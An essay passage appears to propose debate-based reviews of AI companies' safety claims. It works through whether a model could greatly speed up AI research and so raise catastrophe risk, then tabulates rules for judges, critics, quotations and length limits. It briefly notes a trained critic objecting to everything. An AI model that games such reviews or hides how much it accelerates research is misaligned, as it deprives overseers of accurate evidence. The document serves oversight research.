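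Alice argues that Opus 4.6 can't replace even an entry-level researcher, and quotes Anthropic's survey of its staff. Bob could dispute the survey, but his better objection is that, even if every answer in it is right, a model can greatly speed up AI research before it can fully automate it. Anthropic might then build more dangerous systems before anyone has worked out how to make them safe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's overall argument missed this possibility.

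The judge can check Bob's reasoning with some arithmetic. If a model does half of a researcher's work in almost no time, and the researcher does the other half at the usual pace, research goes about twice as fast, even though the model couldn't hold the job. So the survey can't establish the claim without further evidence.

Alice concedes this. Her best answer is that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field, and that METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. Bob replies that public use reveals little about how much faster Anthropic's own researchers were working. Surveying them won't settle the question either, because earlier METR research found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

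By now the two sides are arguing about the chance that the model greatly speeds up AI research and the chance that such a speed-up leads to a catastrophe. If the judge puts the first at 30%, the second must be below about 1 in 300 for Alice's claim to be true, ignoring every other route to a catastrophe. Anthropic's internal records could help estimate the first chance, but nobody has records that would give the second.

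| Point in dispute | What the judge can check | What the judge has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The survey asked about replacing a researcher | The wording of the question | That Anthropic reported the answers fairly |
| A model can speed up research without replacing anyone | The arithmetic | Almost nothing |
| Opus 4.6 didn't greatly speed up Anthropic's research | Very little without internal records | Anthropic, or a reviewer who has seen the records |
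| A speed-up would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Whether each side's story is consistent | Somebody's judgement, perhaps the judge's own |

Later events don't settle the dispute. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year before, which makes Bob's objection look reasonable, but newer models contributed to the speedup. A judge who had to decide in May 2026, when METR published its review, could fairly rule that Anthropic's survey didn't support its claim. The debate would also have shown the judge which two numbers mattered for deciding whether the claim was true, but it wouldn't have provided good evidence for either one.

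### Choosing the rules

Anyone who organises such a review has to choose its rules, and the experiments support some choices better than others.

| Design choice | Finding in favour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides state their claim in advance | In the 2018 image experiment, the judge was much more accurate when the liar couldn't change the lie | A similar test with people and written arguments |
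| An independent critic, free to agree | Critics who were free to agree helped three of the five judges tested by Elasky and colleagues | A test of who should choose and pay the critic |
| Quotations from the sources | Khan and colleagues' AI judge did best with quotations alone, and only quotations and search results helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers overall | A way to quote passages that the company has redacted |
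| Length limits | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge without one | The right length for a safety claim |
| Swapped order, so that each side goes first for half the judges | The smallest AI model tested by Carro and colleagues was right far more often with one order than with the other | Good evidence that order affects people as much |
| A verdict before and after | Carro and colleagues needed both to tell corrections from losses | Any finding that it makes a judge more accurate |
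| Several judges, who vote before any discussion | Votes beat individual verdicts in Carro and colleagues' study, and discussion raised confidence without raising accuracy | A remedy for mistakes that most judges share |
| A judge who can ask questions | None, beyond Irving and Askell's experience with a layperson who had misread the question | A comparison with judges who can't |

Quotations have the strongest evidence behind them, because the studies used different tasks and tested both people and AI models as judges. Current reviews are also weakest on quotations, because companies redact the most sensitive evidence. If a passage must stay secret, some judges could read it under a confidentiality agreement and vote separately, so the organisers can see whether the passage changes the verdict.

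The case for an independent critic, with access to the evidence and no stake in the release, rests mostly on work in economics, such as Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of the two drug companies. It would be safer if a regulator or an insurer chose the critic, but no experiment described here varied who made that choice. The critic should also be able to say that the company is right without losing money or reputation. Otherwise the critic may object to everything, as Bob did in training.

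Length limits involve a trade-off that the experiments can't settle. Bob's objection about partial automation would fit within the 150-word maximum that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set for their critic, but many objections to a safety case wouldn't. One compromise is to limit the length of each speech but not the quotations supporting it, which the judge can open when needed. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test on an old risk report.

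Asking judges for a verdict before the debate might do harm if they then feel committed to it. The organisers can reduce this risk by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and by keeping it private. They also need to decide beforehand what happens when the judges disagree, since a veto and a majority vote can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. That choice depends on how many safe models they are willing to delay to stop one dangerous one, which can't be settled by debate experiments.
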